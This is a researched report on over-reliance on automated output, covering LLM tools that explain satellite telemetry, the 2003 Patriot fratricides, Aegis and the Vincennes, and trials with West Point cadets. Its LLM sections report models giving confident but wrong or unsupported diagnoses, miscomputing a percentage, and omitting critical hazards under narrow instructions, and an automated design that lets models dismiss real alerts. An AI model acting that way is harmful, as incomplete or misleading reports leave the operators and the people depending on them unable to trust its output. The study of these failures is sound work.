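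A parallel run measures false alarms well because every healthy day provides evidence, but it measures missed faults badly because real faults are rare. ESA's Mission 1 had 118 anomalies in 14 years, or about two in an average three-month trial. Injected faults can partly make up for this shortage.

An ESA project plans something similar for a tool that predicts problems with the atomic clocks at ground stations. Policella, Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Innovating Space Operations with AI*, propose measuring its accuracy "in shadow mode until trust is achieved". In shadow mode, a tool runs on real data but nobody depends on its output. But trust is a poor signal for when to end shadow mode, since the assistant's accuracy had no significant effect on trust in the Daphne trials. It would be safer to decide in advance how many predictions the team must check and how many may be wrong.

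### What the operators report and what they do not

Helmsauer and colleagues write that ATHMoS detected all relevant anomalies in the period they analysed. Earlier in the paper, they limit this claim to most continuous parameters, such as voltages and temperatures. They do not say how long the period was, how many anomalies it contained or who decided which were relevant. If there were five, detecting all of them would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 45%, by the formula for injected faults. The result is encouraging, but it does not justify treating the absence of an alert from ATHMoS as proof that a satellite is healthy.

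Because of ATHMoS's design, a lack of alerts also does not rule out a fault. The system processes archived data in daily batches, so it will not yet have analysed a fault that began an hour ago. *Explaining Satellite Anomalies* (Schefels, Ben Salem and colleagues, 2025) reports that it also analyses only one parameter at a time. If a heater switches on and the temperature does not rise, each reading could look normal on its own.

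The operators report that their fixes significantly reduced false alarms, and they show before-and-after plots for individual parameters. They do not publish a false-alarm rate for the whole system before or after the changes. Schlag and colleagues say the rate must be very close to zero but give no measured rate for the satellites in operation. An engineer at another centre therefore could not tell from these papers whether to expect one false alarm a week or twenty a day.

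The papers also include no information on how often engineers investigate an alert, how long they take, or how often the manual check overturns a relabelled detection. The centre could probably work out some of this from its own records. Its display lists each detection with its ATHMoS label, any label and comment from an engineer, and any linked anomaly report. The share of detections that engineers relabelled as normal would give a rough false-alarm rate, and the share with no engineer's label, comment or report would suggest how many alerts nobody followed up.

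## Language models that explain telemetry

ATHMoS gives an engineer a score and a priority, but the engineer has to work out the cause. Several organisations are now building tools in which a detector flags the data and a language model writes a short text that names a likely cause, cites a manual and suggests what to do. Military Aerospace's *Aerospace and Google collaborate on AI for satellite operations* reports that the Aerospace Corporation and Google are developing one such tool. *Conceptual Use and Architecture of LLM-Agents in Satellite Operations* (Campanelli and Hiebl, 2025) describes language-model agents that help operators in a NASA satellite simulator.

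An anomaly score of 92% indicates only that some data look unusual, but a language model's written diagnosis may contain ten claims, and a wrong one sounds as confident as the rest.

### How COMET explains an alert

*Toward Trainable AI Agents for Satellite Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, presents COMET, a tool for universities and small companies that fly satellites with few staff. Its detector, an autoencoder like the one EUMETSAT tried, learns from the mission's own telemetry. When the detector flags a window of data, a language model explains the event using the mission's documentation, procedures and past operational records. COMET only advises, and a person decides what to do.

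The second stage uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a set of documents and gives the language model the most relevant passages along with the question. *Maintenance lifecycle of mission control applications* (Vicente, Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental assistant at EUMETSAT that follows the usual steps. The assistant converts the question into a list of numbers, finds the stored passages whose numbers are most similar, and has the model answer from those passages.

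This kind of search returns the most similar passages available, even if none of them describes the real fault. Suppose a battery sensor has come loose and reads too high, but the mission's documents mention only stuck heaters as a cause of warm batteries. The model could then wrongly attribute the reading to a stuck heater and cite those documents as support. Similarly, a tool like COMET might have explained the early Sentinel-3A warnings by citing records of spacecraft that warm with age. Trollope and colleagues expected engineers to reach that harmless explanation on their own.

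COMET's developers tested it on a public set of simulated telemetry with injected anomalies. The detector found most of them, and the developers favoured recall so that it would miss few. Favouring recall usually produces more false alarms, and each one now comes with an explanation. The hypothetical detector at the start of this reference raised about 100 false alerts for every 9 real ones. A language model explaining those alerts would describe about 100 faults that did not exist, unless it could also answer that nothing was wrong.

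COMET's developers claim that its written stage produces "a traceable, documentation-grounded explanation" for a flagged event. They conclude that the design is feasible and its outputs auditable, meaning that an engineer can follow each output back to the telemetry and documents behind it. This makes checking easier, but a fully traceable explanation can still name the wrong cause. A test of correctness would compare the causes the model names with deliberately injected faults. Engineers may also not check the output, or may check it and still accept an error, as some of the Berlin students did when they opened all the evidence against a wrong diagnosis and still accepted it.

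*PHOENIX* (2026), a design for satellites that repair some of their own faults, trains its models further on data for each task instead of having them look up documents. It cites a benchmark in which database lookups did not meaningfully improve accuracy on spacecraft telemetry. If that finding holds for COMET, its citations would make answers easier to check but no more accurate. Lookups could still be worthwhile, because a model that relies only on its training gives engineers no source document to check.

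### Two projects on Deep Space Network data

NASA's Deep Space Network is the set of large antennas that communicate with distant spacecraft. Two 2025 projects involving the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs many deep-space missions, combined language models with detectors for the network's data.

*Automating the Deep Space Network Data Systems* (Chou, Locke and Soldan, 2025) describes a seventeen-week project that tried three neural networks as detectors. The researchers also fine-tuned a small language model, Mistral-7B, on the discrepancy reports that operators file when something goes wrong, so that it could suggest a corrective action from the details of a problem. Many of the points the detectors flagged turned out to be false positives, and the researchers call all their results preliminary. They did not score the language model's explanations or try the system with operators.

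Their training data are another problem. Of the ten sample reports in the paper, four leave the corrective action empty, five say only that someone reacquired the signal, and one says that an investigation had begun. A model trained on such answers learns how operators restored the link, which often doesn't explain why it failed. Operators can also agree or disagree with the system's verdicts, which is meant to improve it over time. If they over-rely on the system and approve wrong verdicts out of habit, it will learn from those approvals.

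In *A Transformer-Based Deep Learning Approach to Anomaly Detection*, Yermakov, Yun and colleagues (2025) scored their detector against labelled anomalies in six datasets. It had the best F1 score on four, including their new dataset from the Deep Space Network. They then gave one detection to a language model and printed the resulting report as an example, but did not evaluate it.

That report contains a mistake. In the input, three parameters contributed 54.49%, 23.99% and 4.35% of the anomaly's score, 82.83% in all. The model wrote that the anomaly "accounts for 82.83% of the total anomaly score". An engineer who believed this would think that one event, lasting about a minute and a half, outweighed all the others put together. A reader can find the error in seconds by adding the three percentages, which appear a few lines further down. Apart from the mistake, the report added little to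 its input. It copied the times correctly and advised investigating the three parameters, but offered no cause.

### Diagnoses of spacecraft power faults

SpaceHMchat, the chat assistant for spacecraft power systems, has been tested much more. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* reports results on four tasks, using data from a test bench where the researchers injected 17 types of fault.

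| Task | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise what the power system is doing | Correct conclusions | 50 of 50 |
| Run a detector on request | Tasks that succeeded at the first attempt | 49 of 50 |
| Name the type of fault | Correct types, in more than 85,000 samples | 89.4% |
| Advise on causes, risks and repairs | Citations that lead to a real document | 939 of 965 |

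The perfect score on the first task is less surprising than it sounds, because the model followed a decision tree that people had already written. The 89.4% comes from a real test against known faults, and it implies about 9,000 wrong answers. SpaceHMchat gives reasons even when it names the wrong fault, and the researchers scored the fault types but not the reasons. The citation count shows that the cited documents exist, not that they support what the model wrote. The experiments measured the system's output but not how operators used it.

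Two of the paper's examples give conflicting results for the same 52 seconds of data from 18 October 2024. In one, SpaceHMchat finds the readings within their ranges and records the inspection as normal. In the other, a detector that SpaceHMchat runs on test data lists the period as an anomaly. The detector may have raised a false alarm, but a fault can also leave every reading within its limits, as the thermostat fault on XMM-Newton did. An engineer could check the charging current reported in the first example, find it correct and within range, and still be wrong to conclude that the system was healthy.

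Another example shows why causes are harder to check than values. SpaceHMchat diagnoses an open circuit in one of three battery packs, because that pack's current reads zero while the other two deliver 0.34 and 0.35 amperes. It gives the voltage as 16.4 volts and the power as 16.8 watts. But two packs delivering 0.69 amperes between them at 16.4 volts supply only about 11 watts. If the third pack were also delivering about 0.34 amperes, the total would be close to 17 watts. On those figures, a broken current sensor fits at least as well as a broken battery connection. (The text also gives a load current of 2.9 amperes, which fits neither explanation unless the loads run at a lower voltage.)

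The paper presents this diagnosis as a success, and it is probably right, since the researchers knew which faults they had injected. The readings could also have been taken at slightly different moments. But an engineer with only this text could not rule out a faulty sensor, which would need a different repair.

The developers stress that people must keep control of a spacecraft. They also want junior assistants to handle routine cases through the chat, so that senior experts step in only for difficult ones. A junior assistant could get a result "without understanding the specific principles and methods" behind it. This would save scarce expert time, but the people checking routine diagnoses would be those least able to think of another cause. The plan also assumes that someone can recognise a difficult case from the output, but a wrong diagnosis may look routine.

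### What a narrow task leaves out

A written diagnosis can also mislead by omission. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested whether language models fail to mention a danger when their instructions concern something else. The name refers to an experiment in which about half of the people counting basketball passes didn't notice someone in a gorilla suit.

Shin wrote 64 radiology scenarios, each describing a lung nodule and an unrelated emergency, such as air trapped in the chest. Four models answered every scenario under three different instructions, and two other language model runs judged whether each answer mentioned the emergency. When instructed to report all significant findings, the models mentioned it almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the emergency in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet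 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When instructed to report only the nodule, no model mentioned the emergency.

In the last result, the models simply did what they were told. The work-up result matters more, because a doctor who asks about a nodule would still expect to hear about trapped air. The models completed the requested work-up in 91% of cases, so they would have scored highly on a test of that task alone.

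The effect was weaker in 36 driving scenarios, where the models mentioned the extra hazard in 58% to 97% of cases when asked about the car in front. Shin attributes this to more conspicuous hazards, such as a child entering the road. Larger models were not reliably better. On 24 of the radiology scenarios, GPT-5 never mentioned the emergency under either narrow instruction, though many of its answers were empty and only nine pairs were usable for the work-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 in at least 83%. A team therefore can't assume that a more capable model will mention an extra hazard, and should test the model it plans to use.

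Shin did not test telemetry, and the scenarios came from templates, so the percentages won't carry over to spacecraft. But the arrangement is similar in a tool like COMET, where the language model explains one flagged event. If a battery alert and an early fault in a reaction wheel fall in the same window, the model may explain the battery well and leave out the wheel. Early faults in telemetry are usually hard to notice, so they are probably more like the radiology findings than a child in the road.

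Language models that explain telemetry invite a new kind of omission error. When a detector raises no alert, an engineer at least knows that nobody has looked at the data. But a page of fluent text about the battery can give the impression that someone has reviewed the whole satellite, so the engineer sees less reason to check the reaction wheel.

A second model with a broader instruction may help. Shin gave another model the original scenario and GPT-4o mini's report, and asked it to flag any critical finding the report had left out. It flagged all 24 omissions, which by the formula for injected faults is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 12%. On 24 similar scenarios without an emergency, it raised 3 false alerts. If 10 reports in 1,000 left out a second fault, a reviewer with these rates would catch about 10 and raise about 120 false alerts, so only about one alert in thirteen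 would be real. At €200 a check and €2 million a missed fault, the reviewer would still be well worth using, provided engineers keep reading the alerts.

Language models can also remove alerts. *AIVV* (Kwon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for underwater vehicles in which three models vote on whether a detector's alert is real. If at least two vote that it is harmless, the system retunes a copy of the detector, and the copy replaces the original if it no longer flags the reading. The researchers built this to cut false alarms and tested it on three simulated missions, each with an injected failure. But if the models voted to dismiss a real fault, the system would automatically make the mistake that Trollope and colleagues thought engineers might make by hand with the Sentinel-3A thermistor.

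### What an engineer can check quickly

Some parts of a written diagnosis take seconds to check, but each check settles only a narrow point.

| Part of the text | Quick check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A reading | Look it up in the telemetry | Whether the sensor works and whether the reading matters |
| A time | Compare it with the alert and the plot | Whether the problem began earlier |
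| A total or percentage | Redo the sum | Whether the right quantities went into it |
| A quoted procedure | Find the sentence in the document | Whether the procedure applies to this satellite in its present state |

To check a model's claim about what caused a set of readings, an engineer has to work out what else could have caused them, then find data that would differ between the possible causes. For a battery problem, that might mean comparing the power the loads use with the power the packs supply. This requires knowledge of the system and can take more time than the engineer saved by reading the model's diagnosis.

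Checking the telemetry readings that a tool quotes is easy, but it can do harm if it makes the tool's diagnosis seem confirmed. If the tool copies readings accurately whether or not its diagnosis is right, an engineer who confirms five readings has learned nothing about the cause.

The results reported for COMET, the Deep Space Network projects and SpaceHMchat do not measure how much satellite operators rely on these explanations. The Daphne trials come closest because they measured reliance on an assistant that explained its diagnoses, but the spacecraft anomalies were simulated. A direct test would give working satellite engineers a mix of sound diagnoses and ones that name the wrong cause but contain only correct readings and citations, then count how many of the wrong ones the engineers accept.

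## Patriot missile batteries in 2003

Military inquiries have documented in detail how trained Patriot crews acted on wrong automated output during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Within two weeks of the invasion, US Army Patriot batteries, which defend against missiles and aircraft, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both times, the software falsely reported an incoming missile. It followed fixed rules, whereas most of the detectors that satellite teams now use have learned from data.

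### What Patriot automated

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and missile launchers. Its software tracks objects and classifies them by their speed, location and electronic emissions, and by whether they answer an identification signal. The crew was supposed to add information the software lacked, such as knowledge of friendly flights nearby, and judge whether each object was hostile.

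*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the system's two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if a person authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it.

The Army adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. Early studies found the mode's rules too "brittle", meaning they handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly, and the Army initially told units not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for manual control. By 2002 an Army manual made automatic engagement the default, according to Kahn and colleagues.

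The automation worked well for its main purpose. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reports that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended in 2003. It counts eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

### The Tornado

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry into the first loss. On the night of 22 March, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. The crew fired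 after receiving no answer.

According to the ministry's summary, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but in either case the crew had little time to investigate.

The missing IFF reply was weak confirmation that the object was a missile, because the software had already used it to classify the object as one. Anyone who treated it as separate evidence would have counted it twice. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had failed, most likely through a power fault that gave the crew no warning.

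The battery could not get better evidence about the aircraft. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could contact headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. It also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought that with a wider picture of the airspace, the crew would probably have recognised the aircraft as friendly.

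Waiting would probably have worked too, since the software would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting is dangerous if the missile is real. Suppose p is the chance that the object is friendly, d the chance that waiting reveals this, and r the extra risk that a real missile destroys the battery because the crew waited. If losing the aircraft and losing the battery are equally bad, waiting is better when

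p × d > (1 − p) × r

With invented values of 0.5 for d and 0.1 for r, the crew should wait if p is above about 17%. A crew that believes the software never mistakes an aircraft for a missile puts p near zero and fires at once.

In 2003, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and US Patriot units fired at 11 targets, 2 of them friendly. That is about one fatal error per 20,000 sorties, but 18% of engagements. When real targets are rare, even a low error rate can make a large share of engagements mistaken. For the same reason, most alerts about rare satellite faults are false. The only target that US Patriots engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado, a friendly aircraft. One case can't establish a rate, but it supports the inquiry's view that the rules for identifying these missiles were far too broad for the threat from Iraq.

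### The F/A-18

After the Tornado loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone returned it to ready.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 near Karbala as he flew back to his aircraft carrier. According to the official summary reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered a launch.

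In Hawley's account, by contrast, radar interference created a false missile track, and the officer in charge at the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The Patriot missile searched for a ballistic missile, found none and homed in on the F/A-18. If this is right, preparing the battery to fire also removed the check that commanders had just added.

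The agreement between batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. If two radars each independently produce a false track in one case in 100, both will be wrong in one case in 10,000. If the same interference can fool both, both may be wrong in almost one case in 100.

The inquiries also disagreed about blame. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, arguing that there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the investigation found violations of standard launch procedures, but the published summary gave no details. Central Command, which ran the war, decided against disciplinary action.

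### Decisions made before the war

Much of what the crews did followed from choices that others had made earlier.

| Earlier decision | Effect on the crews |
|---|---|
| Programmers based the rules for anti-radiation missiles on types from all over the world | A descending Tornado fitted the rules |
| Training stressed speed and general threats | Crews had little practice at recognising false alarms |
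| The Army did not act effectively on tests that had shown misclassified tracks | Crews had little reason to doubt a classification |
| The Army deployed a battery before its communications equipment arrived | The crew had little independent information |
| The manual made automatic engagement the default | A person had to step in to prevent a mistake |

Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". After the 1991 war, the Army reduced its crews' experience and training. An Army board criticised the "rote drills" in that training and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

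Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he knows the subject well but also has a stake in this explanation. The other inquiries broadly support him. The Ministry of Defence lists training and firing doctrine as contributory factors, and the Defense Science Board says the Army trained operators to trust the software. These inquiries weren't fully independent, however, because the British and American investigators shared information and the Army briefed the Board.

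Whether the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado showed automation bias depends on the definition. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, require that the person had evidence against the output available. They count the Patriot cases as examples and write that operators had noticed incorrect displays. The ministry's summary mentions no such displays in the Tornado case, and the crew had almost nothing else to consult. The crew made a commission error, but the over-reliance lay mainly with the Army, which told crews to trust the system and sent this one to war with few means of checking it. Trials with soldiers have found that some people follow automated advice more readily than others, but a more sceptical crew would still have lacked the codes and the communications link.

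### How the inquiries weighed the causes

Official statements put most weight on the identification equipment. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF failure and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. He named the IFF failure, the broad classification rules and the rules of engagement, but did not mention the inquiry's criticism of training.

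The inquiry listed eight contributory factors without ranking them, but concluded that a working transponder would have prevented the engagement. The transponder fault was therefore a necessary cause, though perhaps not the most useful one to blame. The Defense Science Board notes that the encrypted IFF mode had also performed poorly in many exercises. Across 41,000 sorties, some aircraft were bound to fly with a dead transponder, so a safe procedure had to allow for that. The official summary of the F/A-18 shootdown does not explain why the operators mistook the jet for a missile.

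*Machine Failing* (2024) looks further back, to how the Army bought the software, and argues that operators are often consulted only at the end of military software projects, when changing the design is too expensive. It quotes Hawley on an early Patriot interface that the Army fielded even though it was so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings".

In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 US soldiers at Dhahran. A timing error in the software grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they did not treat the fix as urgent because they doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

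This explanation is compatible with over-reliance, since poor software produces the wrong output and poor training makes people act on it. But the two problems need different remedies, and better training could not have supplied the missing codes.

### Aegis and the USS Vincennes

The Navy's Aegis system also tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire without human input. Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems mode by mode and find them very similar, but they stress that the services use them differently. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the IFF equipment may be faulty and tells crews to seek a closer look from other aircraft. But if time is short and no correct reply arrives, the manual tells them to assume the aircraft is an enemy, which is close to what the Patriot crew did.

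Human judgement did not prevent a much deadlier error in July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and an Iraqi jet had hit another US warship, the USS Stark, the year before. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one.

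The Vincennes crew seem to have misread the data under stress. This was not over-reliance, since believing the software would have prevented the error, and it was not quite algorithm aversion, since the crew did not knowingly reject the data. Kahn and colleagues note that later Navy research also pointed to the design of the display and to confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one already expects. The Berlin students who opened contradictory readings and still accepted a wrong diagnosis had a similar problem, though their expectation came from the software.

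The comparison can't show which approach is safer. The manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues dates from three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it is weak evidence of how that crew had trained. The two services also faced different threats, and there have been too few disasters to calculate an error rate for either. A more recent Aegis case again points to training. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. According to an explanation of the findings quoted by Task & Purpose, the ship's air-defence watch was not adequately trained or proficient.

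### What changed afterwards

The Air Force's immediate response to the second loss was to bar Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. The crews fired no more missiles in that campaign. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for approval, so the rule could have been dangerous if Iraq had fired more of them. He wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

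The British changes dealt with the silent transponder. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

The Army added a fire coordination centre to give battalions a fuller picture of the airspace, and revised the software. In a later operational test of these changes, crews still too often made errors like those of 2003. Trainers now teach crews to question a classification and look for evidence against it. But by 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and operators still changed jobs before becoming fully proficient.

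Hawley gives an administrative reason for the slow progress. If a test reveals a hardware or software fault, the programme's managers must submit a plan to fix it before the Army releases the system. But when the same test revealed poor training, the evaluators had no authority to demand one from the commands responsible.

### From fixed rules to learned models

People wrote Patriot's classification rules, so someone could have read them before the war and checked how they would classify a descending Tornado. A satellite team usually can't read a neural network this way and has to test it on examples. Fixed rules also make the same mistake in the same conditions, so trainers can teach operators to expect it, but a model's mistakes may change when engineers retrain it.

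The reasons for relying on the output apply more directly to AI, because none of them depends on how the software reaches its answer. *Machine Failing* also treats older military software as a guide to the risks of military AI. However, satellite engineers and supply officers usually have more time than a Patriot crew, so they can more easily wait for independent evidence.

A mistake much like the F/A-18 order could happen in office software. A supply officer might press "approve" on a forecast to see the details, without knowing that the button also orders the parts.

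## Experiments with soldiers: West Point cadets and Israeli personnel

The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show that trained soldiers can act on wrong automated output, but not how often they do. Many legal scholars expect it to be common. Shereshevsky (2026) argues in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that these scholars often assume people will routinely approve an AI's targets. According to the paper, they offer little evidence for this and overlook research showing that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the risks are high.

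Experiments in the United States, Israel and Australia have tested whether people simply defer to military AI, and none found that they do. An experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, gives the most direct evidence on over-reliance because the researchers knew which advice was wrong.

### Ten aircraft and a second opinion

In May 2025, Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin asked West Point cadets to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey for a very small amount of course credit. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, taken from an earlier survey of the public in nine countries.

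Participants judged each aircraft by the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. The first five pictures hid the features only partly, so a careful person could still classify the aircraft correctly. The last five left out one feature.

After most answers, participants received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested, but in both cases the advice was right or wrong at random.

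An adviser that is wrong half the time on a choice between two answers is no better than a coin toss, so the best policy was to ignore it. Participants could not have known this in advance, and they got no feedback after the practice rounds.

### Why there are two pairs of error rates

Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. After adjusting for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and background in AI, the researchers estimated the rates at 8.3% and 18.2%.

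The figures doubled because the model includes only rounds with wrong advice, not because of the adjustment. The lower pair divides the errors by all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and so could not mislead anyone.

The trial counts confirm this. Each of the 702 civilians had five easier rounds, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved AI advice, so about 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 of these rounds should have included advice. The researchers report 1,592. If the advice was wrong in half of them, 143 errors in 796 rounds is 18%, almost exactly the model's estimate.

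| Easier rounds with AI advice | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| Errors as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Errors as a share of rounds with wrong advice, if that was half | about 18% | about 8% |
| The model's adjusted estimate | 18.2% | 8.3% |

Even the higher rates understate how easily wrong advice misled people, because some participants had already chosen the wrong answer when the advice arrived. In the practice rounds, civilians got 52% right and cadets 77%. If they did as well in the easier rounds, wrong advice could have changed about 414 correct civilian answers and 199 correct cadet answers, and it overturned roughly 35% and 10% of them. These estimates are rough, because time pressure probably lowered accuracy, but they suggest that the cadets' advantage was larger than the published percentages imply.

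### The 45% rate of "algorithm aversion"

The researchers also report that civilians rejected correct AI advice in 45.1% of rounds and cadets in 44.4%. They conclude that people are more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice, but the counts do not support this.

Cadets "rejected" correct advice in 229 rounds. If half of their 516 rounds had correct advice, that is 229 out of 258, or 89%. For all of these to be real rejections, the cadets would have had to misidentify almost nine in ten aircraft before they saw the advice, but they had got 77% right in practice. Most of the 229 must be rounds in which a cadet gave the right answer, received matching advice and kept the answer.

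The researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, so already agreeing with the AI looked the same as rejecting it. The civilian figure, 718 "rejections" in about 796 rounds, has the same problem. The researchers acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI. However, neither the paper nor its appendix separates people who disagreed with correct advice from those who already agreed.

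The published totals are not enough to work out how often cadets rejected good advice. If correct advice made up 50% of the rounds, subtracting 229 from 258 leaves 29 rounds in which cadets switched to the right answer. If it made up 53%, there would be about 44. Because the estimate is so sensitive to this assumption, the experiment cannot show whether cadets reject good advice more or less often than civilians do. It is much better evidence on commission errors, which the researchers counted directly.

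### What might explain the cadets' lower error rate

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) attributes the cadets' results to training. The academy teaches all cadets about AI, and they scored about twice as high as the civilians on questions about AI. But the researchers did not train some cadets and leave others untrained, and they say their design cannot prove training was the cause.

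The groups differed in other ways. About 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the civilians. Fewer than half of the cadets who received the email took part, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest.

Skill is another possible explanation. The civilians scored 52% in practice, about what guessing would produce. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to that of an adviser described as well tested, so some of the civilians' errors were reasonable. A gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

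The comparison is also less certain because the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The researchers argue that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person still knows little about AI. Recognising an aircraft does not require such knowledge, but three years of using chatbots could easily change whether people believe an AI. The researchers attribute part of the cadets' higher scores on the AI questions to greater exposure since 2022.

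Cadets also changed their answers less often than civilians after advice from a human analyst (6.1% against 11.1%), and the gap was about the same size as for AI advice (6.5% against 12.1%). This makes it less likely that experience with chatbots explained the difference, because that effect should have appeared mainly with the AI. It also counts against the idea that AI lessons made the difference. In the model, people with more background in AI were also no less likely to follow wrong advice. The cadets may have been more confident in their own judgement, whoever was advising them.

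They did respond to the description of the adviser. Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was supposedly well tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing, while civilians switched about equally often in both cases. (These rates come from the paper's main comparison. A summary table puts overall switching about twice as high, at 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, without explaining the difference.)

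The researchers treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be if the description were true, since a well-tested tool deserves more trust. But in this experiment the description was unrelated to the tool's accuracy, and the cadets responded to it anyway, so an exaggerated claim about testing might mislead cadets more than civilians.

Horowitz told Defense One that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Experienced sergeants and mid-career officers might do better or worse. The experiment also could not detect omission errors, because participants gave only one answer in rounds without advice. The researchers therefore could not see whether people become less careful when an adviser they are used to raises no objection.

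### A little knowledge of AI

The 702 civilians came from a larger experiment with 9,000 adults. Horowitz and Kahn used it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) to test whether people who know a little about AI rely on it more than people who know nothing or a lot. They expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their understanding of a subject.

They scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, based on quiz questions, exposure to the topic and experience with the technology. They then modelled how likely people were to change their answer after AI advice. With B as the background score and everything else equal, the logarithm of the odds of switching changes by

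1.289B − 1.547B²

The first term raises the odds of switching as background increases, and the second lowers them, slowly at first and then faster. The predicted chance of switching is 20% for people with no background, peaks at 25%, and falls to 16% at the top of the scale.

The data support the rise better than the fall. The average score was 0.23, and about three-quarters of people scored below 0.32. Nobody scored above 0.86, so the 16% is an extrapolation. At 0.86 the formula gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly, so the sample included very few experts.

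*What is Human in Judgment?* places the cadets further along this curve, towards good calibration. But their average score was 0.41, and the fitted curve peaks at 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, so on that curve they are close to the point where people switch most. The two scores are not quite comparable, since the later one gives more weight to the quiz and also counts the subject of a person's degree. The simple averages in the 2023 paper peak earlier, near 0.2, which would put the cadets past the peak. It is hard to conclude much from the curve.

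The curve also counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so someone who switches often may be relying too much on the AI or correcting many mistakes. A more informative chart in the appendix shows that, among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. This suggests that knowledge of AI helped these people tell good advice from bad, which is more useful for an employer to know than how often they follow it.

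### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

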